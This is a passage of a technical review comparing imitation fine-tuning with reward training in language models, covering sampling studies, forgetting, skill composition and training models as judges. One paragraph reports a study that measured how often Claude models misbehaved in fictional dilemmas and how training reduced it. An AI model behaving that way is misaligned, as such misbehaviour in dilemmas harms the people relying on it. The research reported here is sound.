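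Reward for final answers can improve reasoning in this way as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and 90% of those reach the right answer, while 30% of unsound attempts do. The mean reward is then 0.42. Sound attempts score 0.48 above the mean on average and unsound ones 0.12 below it, so training favours sound reasoning even though only the final answer is checked. Training also rewards every unsound attempt that happens to reach the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

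Their comparison depends on the model that checked the solutions, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 fine-tuned on output from DeepSeek-R1. This model may be more likely to accept reasoning written in the style of reward-trained models. The researchers had it check each solution several times, and the gap remained under both strict and lenient rules for combining the verdicts, but repeating the checks doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them. Even so, the result weakens the claim that base models overtake trained ones on hard mathematics, though it doesn't affect the programming results.

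### Longer training on unfamiliar tasks

Another objection is that the models had not been trained for long enough, or on enough kinds of task. NVIDIA's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and other tasks as well as mathematics and code. Its developers reported that the model could solve problems its starting model never solved. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not purely an imitator of human text.

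Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, then compared the second version of ProRL with its starting model problem by problem. They gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at most problems. ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model missed, and missed 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved 2,388 problems, and neither solved another 793.

The totals combine tasks with very different results. On one graph-colouring task, where the solver must give connected points different colours, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt and the starting model 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every problem. On three other tasks, including a harder version of graph colouring, an earlier version of ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but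 trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

Chance explains some of these gains and losses. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has only a 63% chance of solving it in any given thousand, so nearly half the time, only one of two identical models would solve it. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were almost four losses for every gain. Lucky guesses could explain some of the imbalance, especially where the answer is a small number, because a model that gives more varied answers is more likely to guess correctly at least once in thousands of attempts.

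The losses may also come from the way developers usually train. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sorted problems by how many of eight sampled answers were correct, and trained separate models, each with updates from only one group. Updates from the group with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult tests, while updates from groups with more correct answers could lower it. During ordinary training, models became able to solve some new problems but lost the ability to solve others. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model has made real gains, because continued training on familiar problems can cancel them out.

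### The twenty-step problem

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is 0.1^20, or one in 10^20. If reward training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the chance becomes 0.95^20, or about 36%.

People who think reward only brings out existing ability can point out that the base model could already perform every step, and that training only made those steps more reliable. People who think reward creates new ability can answer that nobody would ever have seen the base model solve the problem. Both descriptions are accurate, and they differ only over whether "ability" means performing each step or producing the whole solution.

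Pass@k counts whole solutions, so it would record this as a new ability at any practical number of attempts. Another common test, *perplexity*, could give the opposite result. It measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over the text's tokens. Yue and colleagues found that the base model gave a trained model's solutions perplexities at the low end of the range for its own solutions, and took this as evidence that the base model could already write them. But they used only two problems and, more importantly, a solution can have low perplexity even if the base model would almost never produce it. In the 20-step example, if the base model chooses among ten equally likely options at each step, the one correct solution has the same perplexity as each wrong one, but it is only one of 10^20 possible solutions.

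Training would still have to raise the success rate per step from 10% to 95%. If only the final answer were rewarded, the base-model barrier would prevent this, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same criticism of ordinary RLVR. A curriculum could begin with two-step problems, which the model solves 1% of the time. If training on those raised the success rate to 60% per step, the model would solve five-step problems about 8% of the time and could learn from them next. This works only if what the model learns on short problems carries over to long ones.

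### Sharpening a model without rewarding it

If a base model already assigns the highest probability to correct solutions, training it should not require an answer key. Making it produce its most likely solutions more often, which is called *sharpening*, should be enough.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this with power sampling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, such as 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the Australian example, this takes Sydney from 60% to 94% and Canberra from 30% to 6%. Like voting, power sampling favours the most common answer even when that answer is wrong.

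A chatbot's "temperature" setting sharpens each next token, whereas power sampling also accounts for what follows. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely solutions, so each has a probability of 0.06. The second has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single solution. Sharpening only the first token with a power of 4 selects the first opening 84% of the time. Sharpening whole solutions selects the second more than 99% of the time, because its one solution is far more likely than each of the other ten. Computing this exactly would require listing every possible solution, so Karan and Du's program repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and accepts or rejects each change according to the probability the model assigns to the result.

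Power sampling, which needs no training or answer key, matched a leading form of reward training at one attempt per problem, and sometimes beat it. *Power-SMC* (2026) later reported similar accuracy from a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster. These results are strong evidence that some of the gains credited to reward come from answers the base model already favoured. Power sampling has not worked as well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter base model scored 10% on 90 AIME problems with or without it. On 30 newer AIME problems, power sampling raised the model's score from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always taking the most likely next token did almost as well.

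Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that some Qwen models improved greatly at mathematics when a program rewarded their answers at random, or even rewarded wrong answers. These "spurious" rewards did little for Llama and Olmo models. As with the random noise added to models' weights, the improvement must have come from what the Qwen models could already do.

Liu and colleagues had found a likely reason why Qwen is different. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38% across five mathematics tests when it received only the question, and 0% when the question came in the layout that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining text included questions followed directly by their answers. If an unfamiliar layout can suppress so much ability, training that only restores the model's usual habits can look like a large gain in reasoning. Since many studies of RLVR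 use Qwen models, a random-reward control would show how much of each gain comes from restoring those habits.

### Sharpening and task reward compared

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two explanations directly by using the same reinforcement learning procedure for both. In one version the reward depended on whether the answer was correct. In the other it was the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gave to the answer, so training pushed the model towards its own favourites. These are their results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, starting from a version already fine-tuned to follow instructions:

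| Method | MATH-500, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 58.3% | 23.0% |
| Power sampling | 65.8% | 30.7% |
| Reward for likelihood, stopped early | 63.5% | 25.2% |
| Reward for likelihood, full training | 19.6% | 10.4% |
| Reward for correctness, full training | 66.9% | 27.2% |

On these tests, power sampling did about as well as rewarding correct answers, and better on Minerva. Training the model towards the answers it already considered most probable helped briefly and then ruined its performance. The cause was answer length, because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. A hasty ten-token answer with a probability of 0.7 per token is about a thousand times as likely as a careful hundred-token answer with 0.9 per token. Training therefore favoured short answers, and the model stopped showing its work. When the researchers calculated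 the probability over a fixed length, most of the damage disappeared.

The methods differed more clearly on harder problems. On AIME and another difficult competition, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did worse with power sampling than with ordinary sampling. Rewarding correct answers gave the best and most stable results. It also raised pass@k at the values of k tested, unlike most of the training that Yue and colleagues had examined. Giving more weight to correctness and less to the starting model's preferences generally improved results further.

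This counts against the view that reward training only sharpens. On hard problems, information about which answers are right had an effect that the model's own confidence could not produce. But the result doesn't show that the correct answers were beyond the starting model. Moving probability from Sydney to Canberra needs outside information, even though the model already answered Canberra 30% of the time. All three models in the study were small and had already been fine-tuned, so the study tests what further reward adds to such models rather than to a pure base model.

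### What a model can reach within a budget

The base model can already produce nearly every answer in a literal sense, if only with a tiny probability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes asking instead what a model can produce in practice, with a stated limit on sampling, search and training, and calls this set of behaviours the model's *accessible support*. Training *elicits* a capability when it makes behaviours within the set more reliable, and *creates* one when it enlarges the set.

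By this definition, graph colouring was a new capability for ProRL at one attempt per problem, at least on the many problems its starting model usually failed, but not at 2,048 attempts. The 20-step solution was new at any practical number of attempts. The definition classifies training by its effect rather than its method, so fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can create capabilities, while reward training may only elicit them. Li and Liu expect reward to create capabilities mainly when something else, such as search, tools or a check on partial solutions, helps the model through unlikely intermediate steps. They offer no single way to measure the accessible set, and researchers can often get the verdict they want by choosing the budget, though stating the budget at least makes that choice visible.

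But pass@k does not measure judgment, no matter how many attempts are allowed. It counts a problem as solved if any attempt matches the answer key, so a program that prints every whole number from 0 to 999 would score 100% on AIME with a thousand attempts per problem, without any ability to tell which answer was right.

Real models show a milder form of the same gap. In Mittal and colleagues' tests, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 87.5% of the MATH-500 problems, but its most common answer was correct on only 66.3%. For about a fifth of the problems, then, the model wrote the right answer, but identifying it took an answer key. Reward training can lead the model to give some of these right answers on its first attempt, which is judgment in the sense of choosing better outputs. To test whether the model can also recognise the right answer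 among its own attempts, researchers have to ask it to choose without an answer key.

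## Experiments that train the same model by imitation and by reward

Comparing a model before and after reward training can't show whether imitation would have done as much, so researchers train two copies of the same model, one on demonstrations and the other on rewards, and test both on something neither has practised. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the copy trained on rewards did better, but later experiments showed that much of this result was due to the demonstrations used to train the other copy.

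### Cards and street directions with changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses two tasks. In a card game, the model combines the values of four cards into an expression that equals 24. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through a city. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model gave its turns as compass points during training, but had to use directions such as "left" or "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

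An 11-billion-parameter Llama model first went through some SFT. From that point one copy received more SFT and another received reward training, with the same amount of computing. These are their scores under the changed rules:

| Task | Shared starting point | More SFT | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
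| Navigation in text, per step | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, per step | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The harm from SFT is much clearer than the benefit from reward, which was only three or four percentage points on the card game. Reward helped more when the cards' appearance changed. After training on black suits, the reward-trained copy scored 41.2% on red suits, up from 23.6%, while the SFT copy fell to 13.7%.

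The two copies differed in more than the kind of training. The reward-trained copy had up to five tries at each hand of cards, with a message from the checking program after each failure, while the SFT copy saw only perfect answers. When Chu and colleagues allowed a single try, reward training raised the score under the changed rule by only half a point, compared with six points when they allowed ten. They also fine-tuned a copy on records that included mistakes and the checker's messages, but it still got worse under the changed rule.

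In the navigation task, the reward depended only on whether each move matched the known route. Both copies therefore had the same information about which way to turn, so the reward-trained copy's advantage can't have come from knowing more about the consequences.

Every reward run on the card game failed without initial SFT, because the base model rambled and the checker could not find an answer to score. Reward training also failed when it started from a copy with far too much SFT, because it could not restore the model's ability to follow a new rule.

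### What the imitator had learned to ignore

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with moves called "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model solved 98% of the Sokoban puzzles, but it solved none when the prompt renamed the moves.

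The researchers then kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old names, and the model solved 93%. It could still play Sokoban, but it ignored the line that named the moves. That line had been the same in every training example, so reading it had never lowered the loss.

Giving the moves random names in each training example fixed the problem. The Qwen model then solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with names it had never seen. Varied prompts were not enough for harder arithmetic, but demonstrations with worked reasoning helped there. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the card game:

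| Training | Trained rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reward training | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

The best imitation-trained model beat the reward-trained model on every test except five-card hands. But it learned from worked solutions written by another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained by reward on the same task, and they kept only the solutions that reached a correct answer. The Sokoban comparison is also weak, because the reward-trained Llama solved only 43% of the puzzles of the kind it had trained on. Its poor results on new kinds are therefore little evidence of how well reward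 training generalises.

Other researchers have changed the loss instead of the data. Jiang and colleagues describe a method called DFT, which multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model already gave that token. This cancels the division by that probability that is implicit in ordinary SFT. If a model gives a one-token answer once in a thousand attempts, a demonstration of that answer exerts a push of almost 1 under SFT but about 0.001 under DFT, the same as the expected push from a reward. The change protects a model from demonstrations unlike its own writing, and Jiang and colleagues report better generalisation. However, DFT loses much of SFT's ability to teach an answer the model never gives.

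### How many answers each method sees

Most comparisons give both methods the same problems, but reward training may score eight rollouts for each problem while SFT uses one demonstration. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*". They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, including science questions and planning.

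Reward training raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem fell short. SFT on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the reward run had produced, came close. Adding about 98,000 *incorrect* solutions raised SFT to the same score as reward training, perhaps because many wrong solutions contain sound steps. The best SFT mixture took 90% of its solutions from the reward-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, and it scored higher than reward training. When Hou and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the best mixture only tied with reward training, at 42.6 against 42.5.

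They attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods, which larger datasets are more likely to include. In a simplified one-layer model, they proved that rewarding every correct answer spreads probability evenly over all the methods that work, while SFT learns only the methods that appear often enough in the demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a similar result. In practice, reward training usually makes a model's final answers less varied, so it spreads probability less evenly than it does in these theoretical models.

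Some of the apparent transfer may come from how the models format their answers. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, about what guessing would score. The reward-trained version scored 45.7%, and a version fine-tuned on single solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. A score so far below chance suggests that the marking program often couldn't find an answer. A model that learned to state its answer clearly would gain a lot on such a test without reasoning any better.

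Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods with plenty of demonstrations. They trained a small language model to walk to named objects in a world described in text. After 400,000 steps of reward training, it succeeded 82% of the time. A copy that imitated 400,000 of the trained model's moves reached 69%, and a copy that imitated a program that never failed reached 73%. When invented words replaced the names of the objects, the reward-trained model scored 74%, the copy that imitated it scored 70%, and the copy that imitated the program scored 63%.

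So the perfect demonstrator did not produce the best imitator. Compounding errors could explain this, since a program that never makes mistakes provides no examples of recovering from them. But the imitators' margins of error were seven or eight points, so it is uncertain which of the two did better.

### What training makes a model forget

Training on one task can damage a model's other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained many copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They varied the training settings widely and gave each copy six unrelated tests. Among copies that did equally well on the new task, the reward-trained ones kept nearly all their old abilities, even without a KL penalty. The SFT ones lost a good deal, most of all after training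 on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference with a toy problem. A small network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, every even digit is correct. Suppose the network gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "2" and "8" 0.1 each, and the odd digits 0.3 in total. The always-correct policy closest to this one removes the odd digits and scales up the rest in proportion, giving "4" a probability of 0.71 and "2" and "8" 0.14 each. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.36. A demonstrator who labels every even picture "2" is also always correct, but copying those labels moves all the probability to "2", which gives a divergence of 2.3.

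They proved that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the policy closest to the original model among those that always succeed. SFT moves the model toward the labels, however far they are from its original behaviour. In their experiments, the trained model's divergence from the original on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy problem and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the toy problem, so comparing weights before and after training is a poor way to judge what a model has forgotten.

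If divergence is what matters, a model that imitates the right labels should forget little. For the toy problem, the researchers calculated the always-correct labels that were closest to the original network's outputs. A network trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than one trained by reward. SFT on a reward-trained model's answers did as well as reward training.

Later experiments support the link between forgetting and unfamiliar demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* describes SFT on solutions written by Qwen3-32B. A smaller Qwen3 model trained on these solutions lost ability on a far narrower range of tests than a Gemma model from Google did. It even beat the reward-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps the SFT loss but changes the demonstrations, using sampling to turn them into text closer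 to the model's own.

But divergence may not be the whole explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after training on science questions. Reward training preserved more of the circuits than SFT did, even where the reward-trained model was no closer to the original by KL divergence. Reward training also improved the model less on the new task, so the model may have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

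The learning rate also affects forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) points out that many studies of forgetting fix the learning rate, or choose it only by performance on the new task, and cites evidence that lower rates reduce forgetting with little downside. Shenfeld and colleagues varied their settings and compared the best trade-offs, so the objection of careless tuning applies less to their study.

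### Combining skills the model already has

Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reward can give a model a new ability by teaching it to combine skills. They invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that the functions could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data. They first trained a Llama model on each function separately by SFT. They then hid the definitions and asked the model for the result of applying one function to the output of another.

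Reward training on pairs of functions also improved the model on longer chains that it had not been trained on. Neither SFT on correct solutions to the same pairs nor reward training on single functions had this effect. A curriculum for the 20-step problem would need this kind of transfer from short problems to long ones.

Other studies have found the same pattern in more natural problems, but they did not train a model by imitation for comparison. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. After reward training on the original problems, a 4-billion-parameter model had 40% accuracy on chains of three problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model had 58%. Reward training that included joined pairs raised these figures to 69% and 78%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown,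 a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Their reward-trained models solved larger problems than they had trained on, with expressions of unfamiliar shapes, but certain lopsided shapes remained difficult.

Reward training works less well when the model practises skills one at a time. In *OMEGA* (2025), it often raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69%, but the improvements did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials, and it stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

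The effect of reward training also depends on what the model learned beforehand. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems and controlled the contents of every stage. Reward training raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were slightly too hard for the model to solve reliably. It could extend a skill to a new setting if that setting had made up about 1% of pretraining, but not if it had been almost absent. With a fixed amount of computing, splitting it between mid-training, which is imitation, and reward training worked better than reward training alone.

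These conditions could explain why the sampling studies conflict. Training on problems a base model can already solve should mostly make it more reliable, while training on slightly harder problems should produce some new solutions.

A more detailed reward can also improve a model further. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a single AIME problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. A reward for the right final answer raised this to 10.2%, and a reward that also gave partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the right answer until it never gave it, neither reward produced any correct solutions, although partial credit brought back some of the intermediate steps.

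This agrees with the theory of the base-model barrier. But the model was tested on the problem it had trained on, and the partial-credit scheme relied on a known solution.

In these experiments, reward added something beyond what imitation had when the model already had the component skills, the training problems required it to combine them, and it solved those problems sometimes but not often.

### Imitators that surpass their teachers

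A model trained by imitation can also outperform its demonstrators. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on records of chess games between weak players. One model learned only from games between players rated up to 1,000, yet it played at a rating of about 1,500. It did so only at a low sampling temperature, which makes the model choose its most likely move nearly every time.

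The explanation is that weak players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of them find the best move and the other 60% are spread evenly over six bad ones, so that each bad move has a probability of 10%. An imitator that always picks the most likely move then plays the best one. If the 60% all choose the same bad move, the imitator always plays that move instead. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to less variety in those games.

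The model acquired judgment, in the sense of choosing better outputs, without any reward. It learned which moves were good from agreement among the players. Imitation can therefore correct scattered errors, but not errors that most of the demonstrators share.

Demonstrations can also include the reasons for a choice. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models on several kinds of material and measured how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score, but separate audits showed no improvement. Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalised better and almost eliminated the models' own misbehaviour on the test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

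Lin and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic, where training on worked reasoning transferred to new rules but training on answers alone did not. The Claude model improved in situations unlike the ones it had trained on, so that result is closer to judgment in the most demanding sense, which is evaluating for reasons that hold beyond the training signal. But the experiment compared training materials, so it doesn't show whether training with a reward on the same dilemmas would have generalized as well.

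### Whose answers, which failures and what reward

Shenfeld and colleagues separated two of the differences between SFT and reward training, whose answers the model learns from and whether it also learns from failures, by training on the chemistry questions in four ways:

| | The model's own current answers | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | Reward of 1 for correct, 0 for wrong | SFT |
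| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

Both methods that used the model's own answers preserved its earlier abilities better than the two that did not. Including incorrect answers made little difference, so forgetting depends mostly on whose answers the model learns from.

Failures can still help a model learn the task itself. Jiang and colleagues describe work in which developers penalised wrong answers but never reinforced right ones, and the results often matched or beat standard reward training. Penalising a wrong answer shifts its probability to alternatives that were already fairly likely under the model. Hou and colleagues instead found a benefit from imitating wrong solutions, so a model can also learn from failed attempts without a penalty.

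All four methods used outside information about which answers were correct. Clay and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3 on its own answers to 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards, which carry no such information, and its accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 86% to about 32%. When they used a broad range of prompts, its other abilities collapsed too. Mittal and colleagues' comparison of rewards for likelihood and for correctness also suggests that information about correctness matters.

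Lin, Hou and Shenfeld, each with colleagues, found that a model trained by imitation could get most or all of the benefit of reward by copying a reward-trained model, although Carta and colleagues' imitator fell 13 points short. In these experiments, training with reward helps mainly by finding good answers that are close to what the model would already write. If people or another model can supply such answers in enough variety, SFT can teach much the same behaviour.

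## Whether reward training makes models better judges of work

Training that rewards a model for solving problems does not require it to compare two solutions or find the fault in one. The model might still get better at judging work as a side effect, and several groups have looked for evidence of this.

### Learning to solve and learning to check

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) took Qwen2.5 chat models of three sizes and trained two copies of each with GRPO for 1,000 steps. One copy earned reward for solving mathematics problems. The other was given problems with answers it had written earlier, and earned reward only when its verdict on whether an answer was right matched the answer key. Half the answers were right, so always giving the same verdict would have been correct 50% of the time. Both copies and the original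 then marked solutions by a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size (parameters) | Original | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't make a model better at checking. That is true of the two smaller models, but the 7-billion-parameter model improved at checking almost as much from practice at solving as from practice at checking. The smallest model may also have gained little at checking because it gained little at solving. Training to solve raised its majority-vote score over 32 answers by only one or two points on three tests and lowered it on a fourth. The makers of Qwen2.5 had already used GRPO on these chat models, so the "original" column doesn't show what imitation alone can do.

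Skill did transfer from checking to solving. Across six mathematics tests, the copies trained only to check answers solved about as many problems as the copies trained to solve them. At the largest size, the copies trained to check solved 38.4% of problems, against 38.9% for the others, and wrote about a quarter as much text. One likely reason is that checking an answer usually means working through the problem.

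Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 released models as judges on nine kinds of task. They measured what a judge adds when a program keeps sampling answers until the judge accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answers equals the judge's *precision*, the share of the answers it accepts that are right. The judge's gain is therefore

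gain = precision − accuracy of the unfiltered answers

The study includes base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Post-training made both families better judges of answers from other model families, especially Qwen3. But when the models judged their own answers, the post-trained versions accepted more of their wrong answers and gained less from filtering.

The smaller gain is weak evidence of worse judgment, because the gain can shrink simply because the solver has improved. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the solver is right half the time, 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 25 points. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the same judge raises accuracy to 96%, a gain of 6 points. The rise in false acceptances is more worrying, but it may not reflect worse judgment either. Phrases such as "let me check" appear in 96% of the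 post-trained Qwen3 models' solutions, so the remaining mistakes may be the ones the models' own checks missed.

Judging answers from other model families is a fairer test, because the base and post-trained judges grade mostly the same answers. The post-trained judges did better on this test, but reward training may not be the reason, since post-training includes other methods and base models are often bad at following instructions.

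Judges accepted wrong answers more often when their own solutions more closely resembled the ones they were marking. A model that consistently gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will also mark "Sydney" correct, and sampling its verdict again won't help. Because of the generation-verification gap, judges also helped more on Sudoku and mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

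### Catching one's own mistakes

Correcting one's own work requires noticing the error and then acting on it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates the two by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the model corrected "1 + 1 = 3" when it came from the user, but ended its own reply without correcting it. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as 1 minus the ratio of the model's success rate on mistakes in its own reply to its success rate on mistakes in the user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that had not been trained for long reasoning.

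Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, possibly because of reward training. However, adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the other models' blind spot by 89% without further training. DeepSeek-V3's average success rate rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 worked solutions that included corrections also reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though most of the tests were about mathematics and over 98% of the solutions were not.

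Tsui traces the blind spot to the demonstrations. In most standard SFT datasets, the typical example contains no "wait", "but" or "however", because people prefer to give polished answers. Solutions written by reasoning models are full of such words. On this evidence, the ability to see mistakes existed before either kind of training, reward produced the habit of correcting them, and imitation could then pass that habit on. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by planting errors in models' reasoning. All the models tested corrected some of the errors, and two large chat models recovered about as well as an early reasoning model on one mathematics test.

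But planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Models may be unable to recognize most real mistakes, in which case saying "Wait" wouldn't help.

Training a model to check solutions seems to help it with harder cases. Chen and colleagues took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked each copy of their model to continue. The copy trained to solve problems reached the right answer only slightly more often than the original, while the copy trained to check solutions did much better. This comes close to testing whether a model backtracks in response to actual mistakes, but the study didn't count how often each copy backtracked when nothing was wrong.

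### Rewarding the right verdict

Developers often want a model whose whole job is to judge, for instance to supply rewards for training other models. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out the usual way to train one. Each example has a prompt, two answers and a label that records which answer is better. The judge writes some reasoning and ends with a verdict, A or B. The reward is

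R = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise

This makes judging checkable even when the original task is not. For example, a program can't score a poem, but it can check whether a judge chose the poem that people preferred. *J1* (2025) applies the method to both checkable and open-ended questions and reports that its judges do better than those trained by SFT or offline DPO.

The most informative comparison is in Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), *JudgeLRM*. Their judges gave each answer a score from 1 to 10. Most of the reward depended on ranking the two answers in the same order as the label, with smaller bonuses for matching the exact scores and for a gap at least as wide as the label's. GPT-4 had supplied all the training labels. The researchers then tested the judges on new labels from GPT-4 and on labels from people. These are the rates of agreement:

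| Training | 3B, GPT-4's labels | 3B, people's labels | 7B, GPT-4's labels | 7B, people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 68.5% | 76.9% | 64.0% |
| SFT | 83.6% | 70.6% | 82.0% | 73.6% |
| Reward | 83.7% | 77.7% | 83.7% | 78.3% |

SFT taught the judges to predict GPT-4's judgments almost as well as reward did, but the reward-trained judges agreed with people 5 to 7 points more often, even though no person had labelled their training data. The reward-trained judges seem to have learned something about the answers themselves as well as GPT-4's habits. However, none of the SFT judges learned from a reward-trained judge's reasoning, and in other experiments demonstrations of that kind closed most of the gap between SFT and reward.

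Reward training alone doesn't always make a model a better judge. In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge biomedical work. They paired correct answers with damaged copies, for example by deleting details from a summary of a clinical trial or changing a number in a medical calculation, so they knew which answer was better. Reward training alone made the judge six percentage points less accurate than the untrained model. The best judge, which was 81% accurate, was first trained by SFT on judgments written by Claude Opus 4.6 and then given reward training. It improved mostly on tasks where answers could be partly right, and gained only two points on exam-style questions.

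De Oliveira and colleagues think the model needed some grounding in the field before reward could help. A judge that guesses is right half the time, so successes aren't scarce, but rewarding lucky guesses may weaken the training. Suppose 20% of a judge's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right verdict 90% of the time, and the rest are no better than guesses. Sound attempts then score 0.32 above the mean, compared with 0.48 in the earlier mathematics example, where unsound attempts succeeded only 30% of the time. The training therefore favours sound reasoning less strongly. Imitating a stronger judge first would raise the share of sound attempts. The experiment used only one model and one pass of reward training, so the result may not hold generally.

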